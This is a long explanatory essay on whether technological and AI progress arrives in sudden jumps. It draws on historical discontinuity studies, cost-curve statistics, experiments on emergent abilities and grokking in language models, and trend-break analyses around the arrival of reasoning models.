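On average, a trend had one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years, which implies about a 1% chance of one in any given decade. These jumps were so big that they still accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The rate also averages over long stretches of ancient and medieval history, while most discontinuities of every size came after 1800, although better records may partly explain this. There has been no obvious increase since then. Seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust discontinuities had happened by 1960.

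A jump on one measure can be very narrow. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable stopped working after about a month.

### Three jumps and their causes

Nuclear weapons are the largest robust jump after 1900. Engineers rate an explosive by its relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of the explosive's weight. This figure rose from roughly 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 in 1945. The earlier trend was one doubling every 500 years. At that rate, the roughly 11 doublings from 2 to 4,500 would take some 5,600 years, not far from the 7,000 that AI Impacts calculated. A linear trend would instead put the jump at three million years of progress. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the assumed trend, "years of progress" is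 at best a rough unit for jumps of this size.

Grace lists four features that may explain the jump. Physicists had recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. A nuclear chain reaction requires a critical mass of material, which created a threshold. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time physicists understood that a nuclear weapon was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale, so there was no long period of small, cheap attempts.

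Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same explosive power, although the estimates are very uncertain. They may therefore be a counterexample to the AI Impacts rule that an important invention should also move some broader measure. The obvious broader measure here is explosive power per dollar, which may not have jumped even though the bomb was clearly important.

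The *first non-stop transatlantic flight* is an example of a threshold effect. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, a speed that the fastest ocean liners did not average until 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend in ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But it could fly only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes became faster and flew farther over the next sixteen years, but the gains in speed did not affect the Atlantic record until an aeroplane could fly roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the record reflected all those gains at once.

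Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. Any missile that got across would break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump. The employer in the earlier example, who waits for AI to become 80% reliable, would cause a similar jump, and anyone tracking reliability could foresee it.

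*High-temperature superconductors* showed both a sudden jump and a lasting increase in the rate of progress. In 1911 physicists found that mercury loses all electrical resistance below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and over the following decades they found materials that did so at gradually higher temperatures. A well-regarded 1957 theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at around that limit, which was surprising mainly because it was a ceramic. A related material passed 90 kelvin the next year, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. According to AI Impacts, the record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and afterwards rose by 5.7, about fourteen times as fast.

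### Jumps and faster growth

As with superconductors, progress in other technologies often changed pace around a discontinuity. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. Those 14 were among 20 trends that had a discontinuity. At most one of the 18 trends without a discontinuity changed its rate sharply. The average annual gain in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour around the time of the first jet-propelled cars. The output of books in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it.

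If the link is real, a discontinuity in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, not just a return to the old rate from a higher level. Grace calls the link a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

The method could produce part of the link, because it can count a change of slope as a jump when records are sparse. The researchers generally waited until the third point of a faster period before they treated it as a new trend. Suppose a measure has been rising by 1 a year, changes to a steady 20 a year, and has a new record every two years. The first record after the change is 40 higher than the previous one, which the method counts as a 38-year discontinuity, although the measure never jumped.

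### Chess, image recognition and Go

Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a reading four years above the trend, in 2008, stands out on the graph. (The earlier AI Impacts page put a jump of just over five years in 2007.)

The researchers found that AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling pictures, was only a few years ahead of the trend. This is weak evidence of continuity, because the contest began in 2010 and so the earlier trend consisted of a single year's improvement. To count as a ten-year discontinuity, AlexNet would have needed more than eleven times that improvement in one year.

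Go, the most obvious candidate, is not among the 38. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, by the researcher Nuño Sempere, quotes an AI Impacts list of research projects that described recent Go programs as particularly important to check, adjusting for the hardware they used. Measuring progress by calendar year is also questionable for AI. *Continuity Assumptions* notes that AlphaGo's jump looks much smaller when plotted against the effort spent on learning. Two smooth trends can't establish that AI progress is smooth in general, and Grace doesn't suggest that they do.

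### Biased selection and sudden spending

AI Impacts treats the 32% as something like an upper limit for technologies in general, because people had suggested these trends as likely to contain jumps. A smaller bias could make the figure too low, since the researchers studied only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps in the rest.

The frequency of discontinuities also depended on what was measured. Sixteen trends tracked product features, such as the size of a ship, that are desirable but not the main point of the product. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six trends, such as cotton cleaned per person per day, came close to measuring how well a product did its job. They had two discontinuities in total, neither large. A broad test of AI ability resembles these six trends more than the sixteen, which is a reason to expect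 fewer jumps than the overall figures suggest, though six trends is a very small sample.

Features can jump because someone decides to pay for them. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile. It was inaccurate, its shells carried little explosive and its barrel wore out quickly. The army built it to frighten Parisians, and Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The pyramids may be a similar case, as nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years afterward.

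A sudden increase in spending might have caused such a jump in AI in 2020, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. The largest AI projects then cost around $100 million, while a secret effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project might have cost a trillion dollars, or 10,000 times as much. But the computing power used for the largest models was growing so quickly that the existing trend would have caught up in a little under four years. AI companies spend far more now, which leaves less room for a jump of this kind.

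Higher spending also doesn't account for all technological progress. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) examined American military production in the Second World War, when the government enormously increased its orders for reasons that had little to do with falling costs. The unit costs of weapons fell steeply, and growing production experience contributed about as much to the fall as technological progress that would have happened anyway.

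### An estimate from fifty technologies

Sempere tried to avoid the selection bias by starting from a list compiled without jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, including radar, condoms and roller coasters, and judged whether each had a discontinuity in its past, mostly after reading its Wikipedia article. He decided that 19 did, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, so 24% of the 50 technologies had a big one.

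He then assumed that closer study would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust, close to the 32% that AI Impacts found. That leaves 4 technologies out of 50, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. He then excluded printing and counted the years to each technology's first big jump, starting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. The average was 88 years, so he put the yearly chance of a big jump at about 1% for a technology that has one at all.

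For AI, Sempere raised the 10% figure to 30% and the 1% annual figure to 2%, partly because he thought GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. He admitted that he had no principled way to make these adjustments and that more thought might change them substantially. His original figures imply about a 1% chance of a large, robust jump in a given decade, and his adjusted figures imply 5% or 6%. The 1% chance per decade matches the rate from AI Impacts, partly because he used a similar fraction to calculate it.

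His individual judgments are easy to dispute. He counted the transistor among the 12 because of the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits possible, but computing power per dollar kept improving at almost the same rate when the MOSFET appeared in 1959. He is also interested in discontinuities, and he suspected that this made him see too many. Averaging several people's judgments would help. His 10% also covers a jump at any point in a technology's history. The popular argument about AI depends on a jump happening soon, or when AI matches people, which is less likely than a jump at some time.

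### What cost curves imply about large departures

Statistical work on costs requires less judgment. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites about a dozen studies to support its claim that each technology's performance improves exponentially over the long run, at its own fairly constant rate. The remaining question is how far a technology tends to stray from its trend.

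Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies that were getting cheaper, from transistors and solar panels to beer. They modelled each one as a random walk with drift:

log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) − g + noise.

Here g is the average yearly improvement, and K is the standard deviation of the noise, the typical size of a year's deviation from that average. The noise accumulates, so after an unusually good year the model predicts further progress at the old rate from the new, lower cost, as it does after a level jump.

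To test the model, they made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each using the previous five yearly changes to predict up to twenty years ahead, and compared them with what happened. The errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, much as the model implied once they allowed good and bad years to come in runs. They found little evidence of heavy tails, meaning more extreme surprises than a normal distribution predicts. Some technologies changed their trend abruptly, but not often or strongly enough to make forecasting useless.

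Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. On average, K, the standard deviation of yearly progress, was about 0.02 + 0.76g, where g is the average yearly improvement. For a fast-improving technology, a typical year's deviation therefore equals roughly three-quarters of a year's progress. Ten extra years of progress in a single year would be about 13 standard deviations above the trend, which ordinary noise would almost never produce.

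Solar panel costs have been more erratic than this average, with g at 0.10 and K at 0.15. Ten extra years of progress in a single year would lower the logarithm of cost by an extra 1.0, or 6.7 standard deviations, and the odds against that are more than ten billion to one. Large deviations are much more likely over a decade. The full formula, which accounts for runs of good years and for uncertainty about g, gives a standard deviation of 0.73 after ten years. The chance of twenty or more years' progress in ten is then about 8%, as is the chance of no progress. If AI costs behaved like this, a decade far above trend would not be surprising, but a sudden jump of the same size would need a cause outside the model.

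These odds apply to the cost of existing products, not to new abilities. They also depend on the assumption that extreme years follow a normal distribution, which the data can test only to a limited extent. The 53 series add up to only about 1,000 years of observations. At the AI Impacts rate of one large jump per thousand years, the whole collection should contain about one such jump, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Farmer and Lafond also note that computers have improved superexponentially over long periods, and that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for about fifty years at a time.

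Later work hasn't found an easy way to predict departures from trend. One rival method, Wright's law, ties falling costs to the total number of units produced instead of to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so knowing total production would not have prevented most of the surprises. But experts can also be surprised when a trend holds. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) observe that most models of the energy system overestimated the future cost of renewable power and underestimated how fast it would spread. They prefer forecasts based on past cost trends, which researchers have tested on more than 50 technologies.

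### Smooth in hindsight

Some readers object to this approach. With enough archives, enough measures to choose from and hindsight, a researcher can make almost any development look continuous. Case numbers in a pandemic follow a smooth curve. European ships may appear to have grown gradually on a chart, but the change felt sudden to the Aztecs. These readers care about whether a change came too fast for the people who had to respond to it, even if a few specialists had been watching some number rise.

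Sempere replied that he had not smoothed his cases in this way. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last, but he still counted it as a big discontinuity because progress was so fast. German submarines became much less effective once the Allies deployed it. His reply is convincing for his own list, where he could use his judgment, but less so for AI Impacts, whose method requires a single measured advance to stand out.

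The AI Impacts data partly support the objection, because whether a technology caused a discontinuity often didn't match how important it was. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, and the treatment it replaced was about as effective for patients who could tolerate it. The *Great Eastern* was one of the clearest jumps in the collection but failed commercially. A smooth curve therefore doesn't guarantee that a change will be mild or that institutions will keep up with it. It does give people a chance to prepare if they are watching the right measure, such as rocket speed for intercontinental missiles.

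## Training experiments: do abilities appear suddenly?

The causes of a jump are easier to study in neural networks than in shipbuilding, whose history nobody can rerun. Researchers can train the same network at several sizes, save copies during training and test each copy. These experiments bear on two steps of the popular argument, the claims that enough growth produces a system of a different kind and that no slightly weaker version comes first.

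### Abilities missing from smaller models

Wei, Tay and colleagues began the current debate with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected results for model families such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and plotted each model's score against its training computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Most test prompts contained a few solved examples followed by a new question. An ability counted as emergent if scores stayed near chance up to some amount of training computation and then rose well above chance.

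On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (adjustable values) and 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP to rise above that level. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

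The most striking case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected that its design was the problem and suggested training a different kind of model at a similar size. But PaLM, which had the same basic design, scored above chance once Google scaled it from 62 billion parameters to 540 billion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts 137 emergent abilities that researchers have identified.

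"Sudden" in these plots means sudden relative to computation, not time. The plots also contain few models. PaLM's training computation grew about tenfold between the two sizes, so a steady climb across that gap would look the same as a jump. The thresholds also depend on the training method. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers, but training LaMDA models to write out intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit sums at only 40 million parameters.

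### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model has the same chance p of getting each one right. If the errors are independent,

probability that the whole answer is right = p^L.

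The chance p equals e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly if the loss falls smoothly. But a rule that gives credit only for a perfect answer measures p^L, which can stay near zero for a long time before it climbs. The same arithmetic applies to a task with ten steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong steps in ten | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
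| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

From left to right, accuracy on each step rises by less than a quarter, while success on the whole task rises more than eightfold.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a fully correct answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they still required a fully correct answer but asked many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. A short test can miss such low scores. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

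Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on it appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match with the correct text and the other giving credit only if the model ranked the correct option first. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they scored the probabilities it gave to the options. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain an ability suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

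More recently, *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) compared 19 models on reasoning problems in Korean. Scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, then rose sharply. But the final step in one set of problems was a simple division, which should not require so much training. The paper proposes that the low scores came from errors accumulating over the earlier steps.

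Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' error was already falling at sizes where the scores were still flat. But they argued that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on tasks where the model only has to choose a category.

### When the whole task has to work

Partial credit is often useless to the person using the model. A bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten goes to the wrong account. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) notes that the measure that matters in practice may be all-or-nothing. When it is, the rise from 0.11 to 0.90 is a real change in what the model is good for, a threshold effect like the employer's wait for 80% reliability. As the scoring argument implies, that change can be predicted by measuring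 accuracy on single steps.

The arithmetic also limits how abrupt the change can be. Each time the error rate per step halves, success on the whole task rises to roughly its square root. If the error rate on a hundred-step task falls from 5% to 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.63% and 0.31%, success rises from 0.6% to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73%. Success on a longer task therefore stays near zero for longer, but once it starts to rise, the climb takes about as many halvings as on a short task. If the error rate halved once a year, success would take three years to rise from 8% to 73%, so a much sharper jump would need another explanation.

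Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to ask how long a task a model can complete. If every step has the same chance p of success and the model never corrects an error, the length at which it succeeds half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

This gives about 7 steps when p is 0.90, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps. METR's time horizon can therefore grow steadily even as the gains in accuracy on each step get smaller.

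Real models' accuracy changes over the course of a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired common words with numbers, then asked them to keep a running total as they received words from the list. Most models made almost no mistakes on the first step, but even the best one tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen steps without an error. Its accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier steps, models became less accurate on later steps.

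Reasoning models did not have this problem. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, could not carry out four steps in a single reply, while R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100. This change of method produced at least a 25-fold gain, which extrapolating from V3's accuracy would not have predicted.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Some abilities still appear at a threshold when researchers score the model's probabilities instead of its final answers. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same pretraining loss got about the same scores, whatever their size, so a small model with more training could match a larger one.

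On eight sets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were school and professional exam questions and math word problems in the two languages, every model performed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−2.2), or about 11%. On the two exams, the probability models gave the correct answer followed the same pattern, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole cause.

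This is weaker evidence for a leap than the word "threshold" suggests, because Du and colleagues describe the improvement beyond 2.2 as gradual. The scores bend upward but don't jump. Their third scoring method, which also considers the probabilities given to wrong options, showed some change before the threshold, though they doubt this was real improvement.

The result shows that extrapolating from weaker models can fail. Someone who had seen only models with a loss above 2.2 would have found no sign of progress on four of the twelve sets. If other abilities have thresholds at lower losses, several of those abilities might appear at once after a large fall in loss, such as OpenAI's in 2026.

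### Grokking and induction heads

More abrupt changes occur within a single training run. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on data generated by simple mathematical rules. A network can memorise all its training examples and still do no better than chance on new ones. Developers would normally stop training at that point, but Power and colleagues continued, and in some cases accuracy on new examples rose from chance to perfect long after memorisation. They called this delayed learning of the general rule *grokking*. Networks with fewer training examples took longer to learn the rule.

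*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found that language models memorised different groups of examples at different times, and that leaps on related tests followed later. It found no single moment when a model had memorised most of its training text and then improved on most tests.

The best-understood sudden change in language models is the formation of *induction heads*. An attention head is a part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to draw on when predicting the next one. An induction head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "Mrs Ramsay" has already appeared in a novel, the head raises the probability of "Ramsay" the next time "Mrs" appears. Induction heads depend on a simpler component, the previous-token head, which records for each token the one before it.

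According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), induction heads form within a short window of training, and the model becomes much better at using earlier parts of the text. No scheduled change in the training settings coincides with this window, and the same change occurred when the researchers trained small models on different text. It makes some predictions worse, because the model now predicts repetition where the text continues differently. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reproduced the effect in a controlled setting, where the loss suddenly fell almost to zero as the heads formed and accuracy reached 99.99%.

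Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found evidence that attention to the wrong tokens holds such abilities back. They studied Pythia, a family of models whose developers published saved copies from throughout training. They took the last copy before an ability appeared and forced up to 16 of its attention heads to attend to the same tokens as in the next copy, which had the ability. This restored most of the missing ability, which suggests that the earlier model could already do much of the necessary processing.

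In a separate experiment, each output digit depended on three of sixteen input digits, and the network had to discover which three. During training, the error went through long plateaus and sudden drops, because a network gains little from attending to only some of the right inputs. When the researchers steered the attention heads toward the right digits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. This resembles the missing-insight argument on a tiny scale, although the network found the insight through ordinary training.

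The internal change can also be more gradual than the change in behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, warns that a model may suddenly show an ability whose mechanism has been developing for some time. A weaker version of the mechanism would then exist before the ability appears, but a test of the model's answers would miss it.

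### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of how individual abilities could arrive suddenly even though the overall loss usually falls smoothly. It proposes that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills and that training adds them in order of how often the text requires them. If those frequencies follow a power law, the loss also falls as a power law.

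Suppose that the most common skill accounts for 1/2 of the model's avoidable error, the next for 1/6, the next for 1/12, and in general the kth for 1/(k(k + 1)). After the model has learned n skills, the remaining share is exactly 1/(n + 1):

| Skills learned | 0 | 1 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable error remaining | 100% | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

The hundredth skill lowers the remaining error from 1% to 0.99%. That drop is too small to see on the overall curve, but for someone who needs that skill, it determines whether the model can do the job.

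Michaud and colleagues found tentative support for the model by sorting a language model's predictions into skills and estimating how often the text required each one. However, a later theoretical paper, *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, which would make the individual steps less sharp.

A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that every ability improves smoothly, and so is a smooth trend in a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. A list of abilities that appeared suddenly is also poor evidence that AI as a whole will leap. A general leap would require many useful skills to arrive together, or a single skill to be the last thing needed for many tasks. Induction heads come closest to the second case because so much text repeats itself, but they form early in training and all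 current models have them.

### Success and failure at the same size

Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Most plots of emergent abilities show one training run per model size, so they can't show how much the results depend on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. As size increased, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, while the share of successful runs rose much more gradually.

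Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one model size and 70% at the next. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 49% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success and reporting a sudden new ability. The chance of seeing no change is 42%, and the chance of seeing the ability vanish is 9%.

These results count against both sides of the earlier debate. The networks still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured their error on a continuous scale, so the scoring rule did not create the difference between success and failure. But the size at which a single run first succeeds is not a fixed threshold. Success required a minimum depth of three layers or a minimum width of two attention heads, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded.

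Because retraining full language models hundreds of times would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues randomised the last part of Qwen2.5, an existing model with half a billion parameters, and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 5% of the text, nearly every run scored close to zero. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% they all reached at least the level of guessing. A version three times as large consistently reached that level at 10%. Much of the difference between the groups came from whether the model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a much less impressive ability than knowing the subject.

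Baherwani and colleagues found the same randomness in when abilities appear. They tested Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random seeds per size, on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue the sequence. All ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million, and larger models generally learned sooner.

### Sudden gains in reinforcement learning

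In reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing grading affects the training itself as well as the score. If every attempt fails, they all get the same grade and the model has nothing to learn from. Sun, Cao and colleagues (*RL Grokking Recipe*, 2025) studied this with puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots. They rewrote the game in a new programming language that no model could have seen. On one type of puzzle, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each problem.

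When Sun and colleagues rewarded a model only for complete solutions, it made no progress. They then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and stalled, with complete solutions still extremely rare. After they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for around 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

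Some researchers hold that reinforcement learning only makes a model reliable at things it could already do in one of many attempts. That would be a speed gain rather than a qualitative change, since a user could get the same result by running more copies. In the *Manufactoria* experiment, 128 copies of the original model would not have found a solution, so the trained model is a better candidate for a qualitative change. Many more attempts might still have found one, however, and the new ability was narrow. In a related test with simulations of bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems but did badly when a problem needed an unfamiliar kind of solution.

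*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of such plateaus. When a model trains on a mixture of short and long problems, it masters the short ones first. If the next problems are much longer, nearly all its rewards on them come from lucky guesses, which teach it nothing useful. Once it can produce some correct solutions reliably, it learns the rest quickly. The theory predicts a plateau followed by a jump when the gap in difficulty is large, so the choice of training problems partly determines how abrupt progress looks.

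### Predicting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues predicted some emergent abilities using models that didn't yet have them. They trained weak models briefly on examples of a task, which made the ability appear at a higher pretraining loss. More examples raised this threshold further. By measuring the shift for different numbers of examples and extrapolating back to the few that fit in a prompt, they estimated where the ability would appear without this extra training. On four standard tests, the estimates were within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability actually appeared. In the best cases, the prediction worked with models that had a quarter of the necessary training computation, which gives useful but short notice of two doublings.

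In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when induction heads would form within individual training runs. He trained 30 small networks that differed only in their seeds and watched each for the previous-token head, the simpler component that induction heads need. It formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The runs formed this component in almost exactly the same order as they gained the ability. The overall loss gave a median warning of only 50 steps, by which time the change was already under way.

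Howe then tested his forecasting rule on new networks without changing it. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 out of 10 runs of a wider network and in 9 out of 10 runs on a different artificial language. The rule failed when he designed a language in which the previous-token head was useful for another reason, giving a false alarm in all ten networks that he had prevented from learning the ability. Combining the internal signal with a measure of behaviour solved this problem. A reliable forecast therefore required knowing how the ability worked, which researchers know for very few abilities.

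The order in which abilities appear is more regular than their timing. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic came late. Combined tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", usually came after their parts, as Christiano's argument for continuity would suggest. Liu and colleagues also predicted much of the learning curve for combined tasks they had held back by comparing the models' internal representations of different tasks.

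Early signs of a new ability may be missing when the task is easy for the model. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found an internal change in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model about 49,000 steps, or roughly a third of its training, before the model learned a difficult task. The study found no such early sign for seven standard tests, which were easy for models of that size.

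### From small models to frontier models

Experiments on small models show that an ability can appear abruptly even while the loss falls steadily. Only some of these jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. At least one abrupt ability can be predicted from measurements inside the network, so a sudden ability isn't necessarily unpredictable.

It is much harder to infer how often important abilities will jump in the largest models. PaLM, a model from 2022, had more than 1,300 times as many parameters as the largest models in Baherwani and colleagues' study of Pythia. Larger models also learned more reliably in several of these experiments, which suggests that learning a given ability depends less on chance as models grow. But chance may still affect whether larger models learn harder abilities, those at the edge of what they can learn.

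Attempts to predict the performance of large models from small ones have a mixed record. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results and found that performance on specific tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Careless tuning may be part of the difficulty. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found regular trends in loss among models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after trying many combinations of training settings. Sixteen combinations per model size were too few to estimate the trend reliably, but with 256 they could accurately predict the loss of a model with 268 million parameters. They warn that small errors grow as one extrapolates further. Even a correct forecast of the loss doesn't show which abilities the model will have.

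Most of the abrupt changes here also happened within a single training run, over hundreds or thousands of training steps. Users see only the finished model, so an ability that appeared suddenly in the middle of training can look the same to them as one that grew steadily from the start. Either can seem like a leap if the previous model lacked it. To tell them apart, a developer would have to test saved copies from the whole run, use enough questions to detect very low success rates, and score the individual steps of each task as well as the complete task.

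## Trend data: the speed-up that came with reasoning models

An ability that appears abruptly within one training run may not show up in a broad measure of progress. To see whether AI as a whole has jumped or changed pace, researchers compare models' scores in order of release. The clearest change before 2026 came in late 2024, with the first reasoning models.

### How to test for a break in a trend

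A line with a bend always fits past results at least as well as a straight one, even when the true trend is straight and the results just scatter around it. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and predicted all the later scores, then added the next model and repeated the process. It decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

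They compared eight curves. In the formulas, y is the measure, t is time, and the fit chooses the other values.

| Curve | Formula or rule | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A possible level jump and change of slope |
| Piecewise line | One line, with a bend if the data justify it | A possible change of slope |
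| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite value at a finite date |

The researchers tried these curves on the ECI, METR's time horizon, and two indices they built themselves, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from the machine-learning tasks of WeirdML V2. They used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line there means the horizon in hours grew exponentially. They also prepared the data in four ways. In one, they interpolated between successive records, because more frequent releases can otherwise make progress look faster.

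Three of the four measures sped up. The reasoning split predicted them best overall, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. On any single measure, several of the accelerating curves also did well, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape. The shape matters for forecasts because the reasoning split implies steady progress at a higher rate after 2024, while the hyperbola implies ever faster progress.

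WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up. Models taking the test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Only about a year of WeirdML results predates reasoning models, so the test could have missed a speed-up. But the result would also fit a narrow speed-up, since the other three measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers that reinforcement learning rewards.

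The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning, models wrote out their reasoning, and users could apply more inference compute to each answer. The trend data can't show how much each change contributed to the speed-up.

### A small jump and a large change of slope

Epoch AI later compared reasoning and non-reasoning models using ECI data from 1 September 2026. The record score among non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The record score among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview.

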